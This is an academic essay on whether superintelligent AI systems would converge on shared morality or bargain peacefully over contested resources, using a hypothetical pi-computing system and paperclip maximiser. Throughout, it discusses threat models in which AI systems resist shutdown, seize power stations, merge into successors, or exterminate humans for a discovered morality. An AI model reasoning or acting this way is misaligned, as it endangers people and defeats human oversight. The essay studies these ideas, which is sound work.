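A realist could reply that an agent that cannot make genuine moral judgements lacks some knowledge, and so is not fully superintelligent. But lacking that knowledge would not make it worse at prediction or planning, the abilities that make it dangerous. Many internalists also hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh moral ones. A superintelligence might not be normal in the relevant way, or it might be somewhat reluctant to seize the station but want the electricity more.

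### Gewirth's argument from action

Alan Gewirth tried to ground morality without assuming that agents have any moral motivation. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts at all is already committed to respecting the rights of others. He tried to show only that an agent who denies these rights contradicts itself, not to prove from outside the agent's viewpoint that the rights exist. The argument would apply to the pi system as much as to a human being, and Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, notes that András Kornai has proposed it as a starting point for work on the morality of AI. A simplified version follows.

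1. I act for some purpose, which I consider good enough to act for.
2. Freedom and well-being are necessary for acting successfully for any purpose.
3. So I must regard my own freedom and well-being as things that I must have.
4. So I must claim a right to them, which means holding that others ought at least not to interfere with them.
5. My ground for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes, so I must grant the same right to every other agent with purposes.

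Freedom here means controlling one's own behaviour through unforced choices, and well-being covers the other general conditions of successful action, such as life and health. Gewirth called the conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. The principle resembles universal freedom, but it also protects well-being and can require agents to help one another.

The pi system might try to avoid the conclusion by basing its right on a narrower ground, such as computing pi or being the strongest. Gewirth answers that it would need freedom and well-being just as much if it were weak or wanted something else, and would still have to claim the right. So the real ground for its claim must be that it is an agent.

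Critics have mostly attacked the step from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player needs to keep her king safe to win, and she will defend it, but she does not think her opponent does wrong by attacking it. Likewise, the pi system could need electricity and resist any attempt to cut it off without holding any view about what the paperclip system ought to do.

Gewirth argued that this position contradicts itself. If the pi system denies that others ought to leave its freedom alone, it accepts that they may interfere, and so accepts that it may go without something it has said it must have. Bernard Williams replied in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that an agent need not make rules for others. It can decline to forbid interference without permitting it, so the contradiction does not arise.

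Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), which answers dozens of published objections. He stresses that the right is at first only prudential, meaning that the agent bases the claim on its own needs and does not suppose that others have any reason of their own to respect it. But an agent that needs freedom and well-being whatever its purposes cannot be neutral about losing them, so it has to oppose interference, and "others ought not to interfere" expresses that opposition. The chess example does not refute this defence, because a player can stop caring about the game, but an agent cannot act while giving up what all action requires.

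However, the defence makes it harder to extend the claim to other agents. If the pi system's claim only expresses opposition based on its own needs, it must, to be consistent, admit that the paperclip system has an equally good basis for opposing interference. It can admit that and still seize the station, just as the chess player can admit that her opponent has good reason to defend his king. Beyleveld holds that an agent that treats its own agency as sufficient grounds for a right must treat the agency of others in the same way. His critics answer that those grounds were sufficient only from the agent's own point of view. The argument seems to require a weak sense of "right" to derive the claim from need and a stronger one to extend it to everybody. Most philosophers who have discussed it remain unconvinced.

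Gewirth's argument faces a further difficulty with AI systems. The pi system's goal is for decimals of pi to be computed, and it may not matter to the system what computes them. If a newer machine would compute more, the pi system might hand over its processors and switch itself off. Bostrom has suggested that software agents that can copy themselves may have little need to preserve any particular copy. Such a system does need something capable to keep pursuing its goal, but it is unclear whether Gewirth's reasoning gives it a right to that, or gives other agents a right to their own survival.

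A superintelligence might also accept that the argument is valid and not care. Nozick imagined an immoral man who, when told that his conduct makes him inconsistent, says he would rather give up consistency. A superintelligence has good reason to avoid contradictions that make its predictions worse, but this one would not reduce the number of digits the pi system computes.

### Intelligence that can question its goals

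Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two ways. When these people say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. When they say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence like that of humans, but greater. A system with general intelligence can ask whether its task is worth doing. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may realise that it is better to lose a battle to win the war.

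Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program. People who fear it expect it to work out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they do not expect it to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can look beyond the board and consider its power supply should not also consider its goal.

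They conclude only that the standard argument for existential risk is unsound as it stands, not that a superintelligence would be moral. They accept that one could repair the argument by assuming that a system might have moral insight without moral motivation, but think this assumption would need its own defence.

Häggström replies that a thought can be accessible to a system in the sense that the system can consider it, or in the stronger sense that the system can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent Go program could consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility. If utility means games won, the statement is false, all else being equal, and a more intelligent system is less likely to believe it. If negative utility means more suffering, or more breaches of the Ten Commandments, the program can see that the statement is true and remain indifferent, since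 it only wants to win at Go.

Dung replies more simply that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, and that moral reasoning is part of intelligence. A superintelligence could therefore be better than anyone at working out what it ought to do and still have no wish to do it. It could also have the ability to revise its goals but no motive to do so.

Häggström illustrates the lack of motive with a paperclip maximiser that considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It would still compare the two goals by the number of paperclips, so, as Bostrom argued, it has a reason to keep its goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the system could not use a more fundamental standard. Häggström answered that its goal would then always have been to make paperclips only until it found something worthier. He later concedes that this is somewhat circular. It assumes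 that a highly intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which anyone who accepts the Tall Order would deny.

He also describes a case in which the paperclip maximiser would change its goal. A more powerful AI can read the maximiser's code and threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser complies, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser rewrites its goal because doing so yields more paperclips, without having learned anything about ethics.

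Humans seem to revise their final goals, which is a problem for this side of the debate. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we do not revise. This is unconvincing, because hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. His other suggestion, that AI systems may differ from humans, is better supported. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function and train the system to score well on it, and the same methods work for a very wide range of functions. Some game-playing systems have moved in endless circles because that collected points. Such systems became very skilled but kept pursuing a high score. However, they were skilled at narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether developers could train the broad abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward.

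### Goals too complex to write down

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that most superintelligences would have to reason about their final goals, because nobody could fully specify those goals in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could ever use because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. A programmer can answer some of these questions but not all, so the system will have to work out for itself what its goal is.

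A superintelligent agent interpreting its own final goal has no deeper goal to check its answers against. Petersen proposes that it would seek coherence by adjusting its beliefs and its possible readings of the goal until they fit together. He does not claim that coherence is enough for ethics, and he cites Allan Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula might aim to maximise suffering. His argument depends on what coherence would require of software.

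An agent with a coherent plan has to be able to rely on its future selves. Petersen borrows the philosopher Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who does not care about pain on any future Tuesday. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but she knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the appointment. Petersen concludes that Hortense is hardly one agent.

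For software that can copy itself and exchange memories, there is no sharp line between a future self and a different system that carries on the same goal. Petersen argues that there is also no sharp line between the system and the designers whose purposes it inherited, and the designers inherited purposes from other people. A paperclip-making system that asks what its paperclips are for would therefore have to consider its designers' goals and eventually everyone's, including those that conflict. Petersen thinks that finding a coherent goal among all of these is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

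He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical". He makes an exception for goals simple enough to need no interpretation. If programmers can define a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and a system with the goal of making such paperclips can become superintelligent, "we would still be in serious trouble".

Petersen's argument is least persuasive when it moves from an agent's successors to its designers. A paperclip maximiser has reason to care whether its successors share its goal, because they will affect how many paperclips exist, but a dead designer's wishes have no such effect. Similarly, many people use contraception even though they know that natural selection shaped them to reproduce. The argument works better for a system built to work out what its designers meant by the goal they gave it. Such a system might well become ethical,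 but because of its design rather than through reasoning alone.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that large language models already combine intelligence with values. No agent can examine every course of action. A chess game with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns allows about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe, and real life is far less constrained. Heylighen thinks values narrow the search to what is relevant, and that language models learn these values along with facts from human writing, so a model designing a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material.

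He is probably right that an intelligent agent needs some way of ignoring most possibilities, but it need not be an ethical one. An agent that attended only to what affects paperclip output would also have fewer possibilities to consider. As Dung points out, developers train commercial language models by reinforcement learning too, so the models' behaviour does not come from human writing alone. Agreement between two models that learned from the same human writing would not count as convergence.

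### Whether anyone could build an exception

Armstrong argues that if the orthogonality thesis were false, intelligence would rule out some goals beyond a few exceptions like those Bostrom allows. No efficient agent could have such a goal, even if a whole society spent a million years and vast resources trying to build such an agent. He finds this extraordinary, since people seem able to pursue almost anything with enough incentive.

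He then considers convergence, the claim that all human-designed superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Designers with other goals would try to prevent this if they saw it coming, so convergence requires all of them to fail. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

He also describes how to build an exception. Suppose people can make an oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. They could connect it to an ordinary AI programmed to maximise paperclips, which would query the oracle for the action that produces the most paperclips and then take it. Together they would form a superintelligent paperclip maximiser. Anyone who thinks superintelligence guarantees good goals has to explain why nobody could build this combination.

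Armstrong's argument is a good one against the view that every superintelligence must be moral, but it doesn't show much about how common moral ones would be. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that Armstrong refutes only an overly strong form of convergence. The claim that superintelligences would share rules could survive a few exceptions. If 99 out of 100 superintelligences came to accept the same morality, they might be able to restrain the other one.

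Intelligent agents may also tend towards one of a few moralities. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that an agent's goal changes as the agent reflects, until further reflection no longer changes it. If the orthogonality thesis is true, almost any goal can be such an endpoint, and if the Tall Order is true, only one can. If there were five or ten endpoints, the result would depend on each system's starting goal, so the pi system and the paperclip system could end up with different moralities however long they reflected.

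The evidence from humans is mixed. Armstrong observes that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and that a few, such as Shirō Ishii, did evil things. In a short summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's counterpoint that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But many of those who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives and had lost their posts, so their departure is weak evidence that intelligence gave them moral insight. Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning has gradually led people to extend moral concern beyond their own family and tribe. Even if he is right, humans are one species with a long history of living in groups, so reasoning may have extended a concern for others that they already had. An arbitrary superintelligence might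 have no such concern.

Agents could also reach similar rules for practical reasons, with no moral truth involved. A society that valued only paperclips and another that valued only staples might both forbid theft among their members as long as theft reduced output.

### Certainty and tolerance

The arguments so far would make agents agree by giving them the right answer. The computer scientist Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests instead that agents may leave one another alone because they are unsure of the answer. He proposes two conjectures:

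- **Totalitarian convergence:** powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will try to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases.
- **Pluralistic non-convergence:** powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do this, unless the other agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

An agent that is sure of its goal will expect other agents to get in its way sooner or later, so it has more reason to remove them than an agent that is unsure. Eckersley adds that moral certainty has often accompanied totalitarian politics among humans.

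He does not prove either conjecture, but he does prove a theorem about cycles of moral judgements. The three judgements in Sen's example of the two readers form such a cycle. An agent that takes all three seriously could spread its confidence over several complete rankings of the outcomes. But every complete ranking violates at least one of the judgements, so the agent must give at least one of them a one-in-three chance or more of being violated. For a cycle of *n* judgements, that chance is at least 1/*n*. The theorem gives agents a reason to be uncertain when their principles conflict, but it does not show that uncertain agents will be tolerant.

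There is reason to doubt that they will. Suppose a system thinks its objective is equally likely to be computing pi or making paperclips. It is as uncertain as it could be between the two, but either objective would benefit from the whole output of the power station. The second conjecture may make an exception for this case, since anyone else who uses the station threatens both objectives, but that exception would cover most conflicts over resources. Uncertainty would protect others more if the system thought their freedom might be valuable in itself, or that they might know something about what its objective should be.

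### What a discovered morality could demand

Even if the Tall Order is true and every superintelligence discovers and follows the same morality, that morality need not be universal freedom. A Kantian morality might come close. But Häggström discusses the possibility, which Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014), that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, meaning that only pleasure and suffering matter. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as it could into hedonium, the arrangement that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so the superintelligence would kill everyone.

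Bostrom suggested that if humans can still choose what a superintelligence will value, they could compromise by keeping the Milky Way and letting the superintelligence convert almost everything else, about a hundred billion galaxies. But if discovering the true morality compelled every superintelligence to follow it, humans would not have that choice. Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction, perhaps brought about without harming any existing human, is ethically best, but they doubt that "risk" would then be the right word. Dung adds that people probably ought not to resist in that case.

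A discovered morality could also require interference in much less extreme cases. If the paperclip system ran its furnaces with software that could suffer, a morality that gave great weight to suffering might require the pi system to stop it, even though universal freedom between the two systems would forbid this. If several divisions of the electricity were equally right under the true morality, two perfectly moral systems could still choose different ones and would need another way to agree on one.

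If Eckersley's first conjecture is right, discovering moral truths could also make some agents less tolerant. A superintelligence that had established beyond doubt that the world should contain as much pleasure as possible would have a certain and open-ended objective. It might have no conflict with other superintelligences that had reached the same conclusion, but it would have reason to disempower humans who disagreed.

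## Bargaining to avoid the cost of conflict

Two systems with no ethical views in common may still both want to avoid a fight that would destroy something they value, such as a power station. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a theory of war around this motive. War destroys some of what the parties value, so both would have been better off agreeing to the final division without fighting. Fearon asks what prevents rational parties from doing so. He was writing about states, but his argument requires only two parties that want the same thing, some chance that each would win, and a cost of fighting.

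### The range of possible deals

Suppose the whole station is worth 100 to either system, the pi system would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The pi system can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the paperclip system can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both therefore prefer any division that gives the pi system between 50 and 70 to a war. If the pi system gets 60 and the paperclip system gets 40, each gets 10 more than it could expect from fighting.

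If the stakes are worth 1, A would win a war with probability p, and the war's costs to each side are c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, both sides prefer peace when A's share lies between p − c<sub>A</sub> and p + c<sub>B</sub>. This range is as wide as the two costs combined, so there are more deals that can prevent a more destructive war.

The result depends on three assumptions, which Fearon considers mild. Each side must have some true probability of winning, the parties must be able to divide the stakes finely, and neither may prefer a gamble to a sure share of the same average value. If both sides dislike risk, both prefer some deals to war even when fighting costs nothing.

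Kant thought that agents without a public authority could have no secure rights against one another. Fearon agrees that the lack of an authority matters, but denies that it explains war by itself. Fighting harms both sides whether or not anyone can punish it, so they still have a reason to settle. An explanation of war therefore has to show what prevents a settlement. Fearon considers three possible obstacles: private information, inability to commit, and stakes that the parties cannot divide.

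### Private information

The range disappears if each side is too confident. If the pi system puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and the paperclip system puts its own at 0.7, they will demand at least 70 and 60, but the station is worth only 100. Fearon argues, following the economist John Harsanyi, that fully rational agents with the same information would give the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something the other does not, such as the existence of a hidden weapon. They could resolve the disagreement by telling each other the truth, but each gets better terms if the other overestimates its strength or willingness to fight.

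Suppose the pi system knows the odds but not what a fight would cost its rival. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost is 30 and a 40% chance that it is 10, and it can make one final demand. The paperclip system will accept a demand for 69 in either case. A demand for 89 would leave it 11. It will accept that if fighting would cost it 30, because it could then expect only 10 from a war, but it will fight if the cost is 10. The larger demand is worth 0.6 × 89 + 0.4 × 50 = 73.4 on average, so the pi system does better by demanding 89 and accepting a 40% risk of a war that neither side wants.

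The paperclip system can't prevent this by announcing that it would lose only 10 in a fight, since it would announce the same if it stood to lose 30. Fearon proves for a model of this kind that such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided that the side making the demand does not randomise. Proving strength can also weaken the side that does it. Before the war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia just by saying how good its forces were, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

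Fearon admits that his explanation may fit human wars imperfectly. He knew of no clear case in which an opponent's firmness led leaders to lower their own estimate of winning, although it often changed their view of the opponent's willingness to fight. He suggests that disagreements about strength may come more from the limits of human reasoning than from secrets. If so, better reasoning would remove one common cause of human wars.

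### Deals that one side would later break

Even two systems that know everything about each other may be unable to make a deal that lasts. Suppose both know that new hardware will soon raise the pi system's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.9. The pi system could then expect 80 from a war, so a later settlement would leave the paperclip system with at most 20. The paperclip system can expect 30 if it fights now. Both would prefer a permanent 60-40 division to war, but the pi system would have reason to demand a new division once it was stronger.

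This example assumes that the pi system can't make up the difference in advance. In Fearon's model, the pi system can give up everything at issue in the period before its power grows. Suppose that period accounts for a tenth of the station's total value. The paperclip system would get 10 immediately and at most a fifth of the remaining 90, for a total of 28, which is still less than 30. If the period accounted for a fifth of the value, the paperclip system could get 20 and then up to 16, for a total of 36, so a deal would be possible. Fast shifts in power are therefore more dangerous than slow ones of the same size.

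This can happen even if neither system misjudges the other's motives. The paperclip system attacks because it expects the terms of peace to be bad, not because it expects the pi system to attack later. The pi system might prevent the war by not installing the new hardware, and Fearon notes that a rising power can have reason to limit its own strength. But it would have to convince the paperclip system that it would not install the hardware the following month.

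A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem. If the pi system would win with probability 0.75 by attacking first but only 0.45 by defending, it needs more than 65 to refrain. The paperclip system, which would win with probability 0.55 by attacking first, needs more than 45. No division of 100 gives both enough. Fearon thinks that among states such advantages have usually narrowed the range of deals rather than eliminated it.

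The thing in dispute can also be a source of power, as electricity is for both systems. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon adds that this leads to war only if the smallest possible concession sharply changes each side's odds of winning. The two systems could probably trade electricity a little at a time, but a system that gave up the station's only control room might lose every later dispute.

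### Stakes that cannot be divided

The pi system may need the whole station for a single calculation, so 60% of it would be no use. Fearon accepts that such indivisibility could lead to war but finds this explanation less convincing than the others, because the parties can usually take turns, compensate one another with something else, or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. A lottery that gave the pi system the station with probability 0.6 would be worth 60 to it and 40 to its rival, 10 more for each than war would be.

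If the paperclip system loses the draw, it can accept nothing or fight for an expected 30, so it will fight unless something binds it to the result. For this reason, Powell (2006) argues that the real problem is commitment and that indivisible stakes are not a separate cause of war.

### What superintelligence would remove

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask when advanced AI systems would fight. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or better. One part of their series, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adapts Fearon's list of causes of conflict.

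Such systems might be much better than states at sharing private information. Each could let its rival inspect a copy of it. If an inspection would expose weaknesses, the two could make copies that examine each other in isolation and send back only what the bargain requires. Agents will sometimes disclose information without such arrangements. If systems can prove their strength, the strongest will do so because weaker rivals will then give in. The next strongest will follow so that nobody mistakes them for weaker systems, and so on down the scale. Clifton adds that at least one peaceful equilibrium always exists if agents can make binding promises and disclose information in return for them.

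These abilities might arrive too late, because early systems might be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect a rival or redesign themselves. A system that could make itself transparent might also choose not to, because its rival could use that time to get ahead. A mature superintelligence would have neither problem, but a war among earlier systems could determine which systems reach that stage. Other limits might be permanent. If simulating a very complex system in many situations is the only way to learn how willing it is to fight, verification may take too much computation even for another superintelligence.

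Clifton also names a cause of war that Fearon leaves out, because Fearon assumes that the parties will coordinate on an efficient outcome if one exists. Two systems might each commit to a demand before learning what the other has committed to, and the demands might be incompatible. Making commitments more credible would not prevent this, and it could make matters worse by encouraging systems to issue threats that they would then have to carry out.

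Some goals also make war less bad for an agent. A spiteful agent counts its rival's losses as a gain, which offsets some of its own losses and narrows the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. Clifton considers it unlikely that any system would see no downside to war, but thinks milder spite could arise if developers select systems for outperforming their opponents rather than for doing well. The orthogonality thesis allows highly capable agents to be spiteful, so this counts against the claim that sufficiently capable agents would avoid war whatever their goals.

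### Peace among humans as a guide

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the same theory to conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He argues that peace among humans depends on shared information, fairly stable balances of power and boundaries that both sides recognise, and that AI systems may lack all of these. He calls this the "fragility of culture".

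Nobody has fought a war against AI systems, whereas human adversaries often know each other from earlier wars fought with familiar weapons. Benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of victory, and the two sides might also reason differently about the same evidence. The balance of power could change quickly, because AI systems become more capable with more data and computing power, sometimes suddenly, and may come to improve themselves. A compromise on self-improvement might not help, since even limited self-improvement would make the AI systems somewhat stronger. Goldstein thinks off-switches raise the same difficulty in reverse.

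The recognisable lines are what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, options that stand out enough that each side expects the other to choose them. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit a war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. Each side therefore does best to limit the war if it expects the other to do the same, and to fight without limits if it does not. Humans have used rivers, coastlines and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons as limits. Such a line usually has to mean something similar to both sides. For example, if an AI system has no cities or civilians, humans can't offer to spare them in return for the AI sparing human ones.

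Fearon was less worried about this kind of problem, because two states that both want restraint can talk. Talking would help two AI systems too, but they would still need a limit that both could observe and had reason to respect.

Goldstein's argument applies only partly to the two systems at the power station. They might have more in common with each other than either has with humans. Both depend on processors and electricity, so sparing data centres might be an obvious limit for both. They might also be able to inspect each other in ways that humans and AI systems cannot. But like humans and AI systems, they would have no history of earlier conflicts to learn from, and their relative power could change even faster than it would between humans and AI. Goldstein's remedies include capping the growth of AI capabilities and giving AI systems a territory of their own. People would have to arrange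 these remedies, and nothing in his argument suggests that intelligent systems would adopt them on their own.

### Merging into one agent

The two systems could also build a single successor that pursues both their goals and give it control of the station, which Clifton calls a "value handshake". Once the successor was in control, neither system could use a gain in power to demand better terms. Merging would therefore solve the problem of the new hardware, if the systems could finish before either attacked and could check that the successor was what they had agreed on.

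Quite different goals can be merged. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) explains that a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, can express any preferences that are complete (they compare every pair of outcomes) and transitive (they contain no cycles). One way to merge two utility functions is to multiply each by a weight and add the results.

A theorem of Harsanyi's supports this method. As Critch and Russell (2017) state it in *Servant of Many Masters*, if two parties have the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities:

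w × U<sub>1</sub> + (1 − w) × U<sub>2</sub>

Here U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub> are the two systems' utilities, and w is the weight, between 0 and 1, on the pi system's utility. Suppose half the current is worth 20 to either system and all of it is worth 30, because the later units are less useful. An even split then has a weighted sum of 20, giving the pi system everything has a sum of 30w, and giving the other system everything has a sum of 30(1 − w). The successor will split the current evenly if w is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise give all of it to the system with the greater weight.

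Critch (2017) shows in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that fixed weights no longer work when the parties hold different beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10% chance that it will look green, and Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. This is in effect a bet that both expect to win, and no robot with fixed weights can offer them both as much.

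Critch proves that a Pareto-optimal machine must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's share of the total weight rises to 0.9. This is above two thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If the pi system were consistently the better predictor, a merged successor would come to serve the pi system's goal almost exclusively. The paperclip system would have agreed to this rule because it expected to be the better predictor itself.

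Two superintelligences that had shared all their information might not disagree much, and the weights would then stay nearly fixed. But these theorems don't determine the initial weights, and Pareto-optimality allows even a weight of zero for one party. Each party compares the merger with what it could get without one. At the power station, the pi system could get 50 without a merger and its rival 30, so the pi system can insist on a better outcome. Critch notes that each party has an incentive to exaggerate how well it could do without a merger, which brings back the problem of private information.

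Merging also gives up universal freedom between the two systems, because neither keeps a sphere in which it can act as it likes. The successor does whatever produces the highest weighted sum, even if that means using all of one side's old equipment for the other side's goal.

### Terms that follow power

With costs of 10 on each side, the possible deals depend on the odds as follows.

| Pi system's chance of winning | Shares for the pi system that both prefer to war | Can they agree on an even split? |
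|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Between 40 and 60 | Yes |
| 0.6 | Between 50 and 70 | No, since the pi system expects 50 from war |
| 0.9 | Between 80 and 100 | No |

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence, similarly predicts a settlement that divides the stakes roughly in proportion to military strength. The division also depends on what each side would lose by fighting. If the pi system had a 0.6 chance of winning, but the paperclip system kept copies of itself elsewhere and lost nothing by fighting, the paperclip system could refuse any division that gave the pi system more than 60. Bargaining therefore favors a party that is hard to hurt, while a rule of equal freedom would not give it more for that reason.

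Universal freedom would give the paperclip system the same claim in every row of the table. Under a bargain, its claim is limited by how much the pi system would lose by refusing, so the claim shrinks as the pi system grows stronger. Two systems of about equal strength might well agree on equal terms, but a much weaker third system could not expect the same terms.

The case for a general rule is stronger if many systems have to deal with one another repeatedly. Bargaining once over a rule would be faster than negotiating each dispute over electricity, metal or land separately, and systems that didn't know which of them would later be strongest might all prefer terms that protect the weaker side. But a system that already expected to be the strongest would have less reason to accept equal terms, and the others could get it to agree only by offering something in return or by making it worse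 off if it refused.

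## Rules kept up by repeated dealing and enforcement

Once the two systems have agreed to share the power station, each still needs a reason to keep the agreement next week. David Hume described this problem in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Two farmers each need help with their harvest, and one's corn is ripe today while the other's will be ripe tomorrow. The farmer with the later crop would have to help first. He expects that his neighbour will have no reason to return the favour once the neighbour's corn is in, so he doesn't help. The neighbour doesn't help him either, and both lose their harvests.

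Hume's farmers lack the good will towards each other that would solve the problem. Expecting to be neighbours for many years could also help, because a farmer who did not help his neighbour this summer would then harvest alone next summer.

### The threat of retaliation

Suppose the two systems face the prisoner's dilemma every day, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Let δ be the weight a system gives to tomorrow's payoff compared with today's. A δ of 0.9 can mean that the system is slightly impatient, or that it sees a 10% chance that they won't play again tomorrow.

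If the pi system always cooperates, it gets

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If it defects today, it gets 5 once and then 1 a day:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A breach gains the pi system 2 today but loses it 2 on every later day. If it cares at least half as much about each day as about the day before, the later losses are at least as large as the gain. Each system would carry out the threat from self-interest alone, because once both expect defection, defecting is the best either can do.

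Retaliation can be temporary. One day is never enough, because the loss of 2 comes a day later than the gain of 2, but two days are enough if δ is at least about 0.62. A shorter punishment requires more patience, but it does less damage if one system misreads a meter and punishes a breach that never happened.

A δ above 0.5 makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two very patient systems will both defect every day if each expects the other to.

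### Too many stable rules

Permanent cooperation and permanent conflict are two of a vast number of equilibria. The general result is the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version for players who discount the future. Roughly, if the players are patient enough, any combination of average payoffs that the game allows can be sustained in an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting. With more than two players, the theorem also requires a technical condition that makes it possible to reward players who punish others.

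This includes very unequal arrangements. Suppose the pi system takes the whole station for three days, shares it for two, and then repeats the cycle, while the paperclip system cooperates throughout. The pi system averages 4.2 a day and the paperclip system 1.2. If either departs from the pattern, they fight forever and get 1 a day each. With δ at about 0.95 or above, the paperclip system does best to go along with the pattern, since 1.2 is better than 1. The same pattern with the roles reversed is just as stable, and so is equal sharing.

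Repetition can therefore explain why the systems follow a rule, but not which rule they follow. Watching them for a while would not settle much either. Rasmusen (1992) showed that the standard requirement that threats be credible rules out virtually no behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Two perfectly rational superintelligences could make almost any sequence of moves over a thousand days.

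The theorem is a serious problem for the claim that sufficiently capable agents would converge on the same rules. Two pairs of systems with the same intelligence, patience and goals could settle into different rules, one equal and the other exploitative, without any system making a mistake. The theorem offers more support for the hope of peace, since most of these arrangements involve much less fighting than permanent conflict.

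### Property without morality

Agents also need a way to decide who gets what when two of them want the same thing. The hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith used to study contests between animals, models how they might do this without any idea of fairness. Two agents meet over a prize worth 4. A hawk fights for it and a dove gives way. Two doves share the prize. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses 10, while the other takes the prize. Each hawk has an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is (4 − 10)/2 = −3.

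| | Other plays hawk | Other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Plays hawk** | −3 | 4 |
| **Plays dove** | 0 | 2 |

If the agents can't tell their positions apart, the stable result is for each to play hawk with probability 0.4. A hawk then expects 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a dove expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so neither choice is better. But in 16% of meetings both agents play hawk and fight.

Now suppose one agent already holds the prize when the other arrives, and both can see who holds it. They can then follow a rule like the one in Sugden's example, "keep what you hold, respect what others hold", by playing hawk as holder and dove as newcomer. They never fight, and an agent that is the holder half the time averages 2. Neither agent gains by breaking the rule, so each has a reason to follow it even without believing that the holder deserves the prize. A newcomer that attacked would expect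 −3 instead of 0, and a holder that offered to share would get 2 instead of 4.

The opposite rule is just as stable. If holders always give way to newcomers, a newcomer does best to attack and a holder does best to leave, and each again averages 2. This rule would be worse in practice, because no system would build a furnace on a site it had to surrender to the next arrival. But a single holder that stood its ground would end up fighting a newcomer that expected it to leave, so agents could get stuck with the rule unless many of them switched together.

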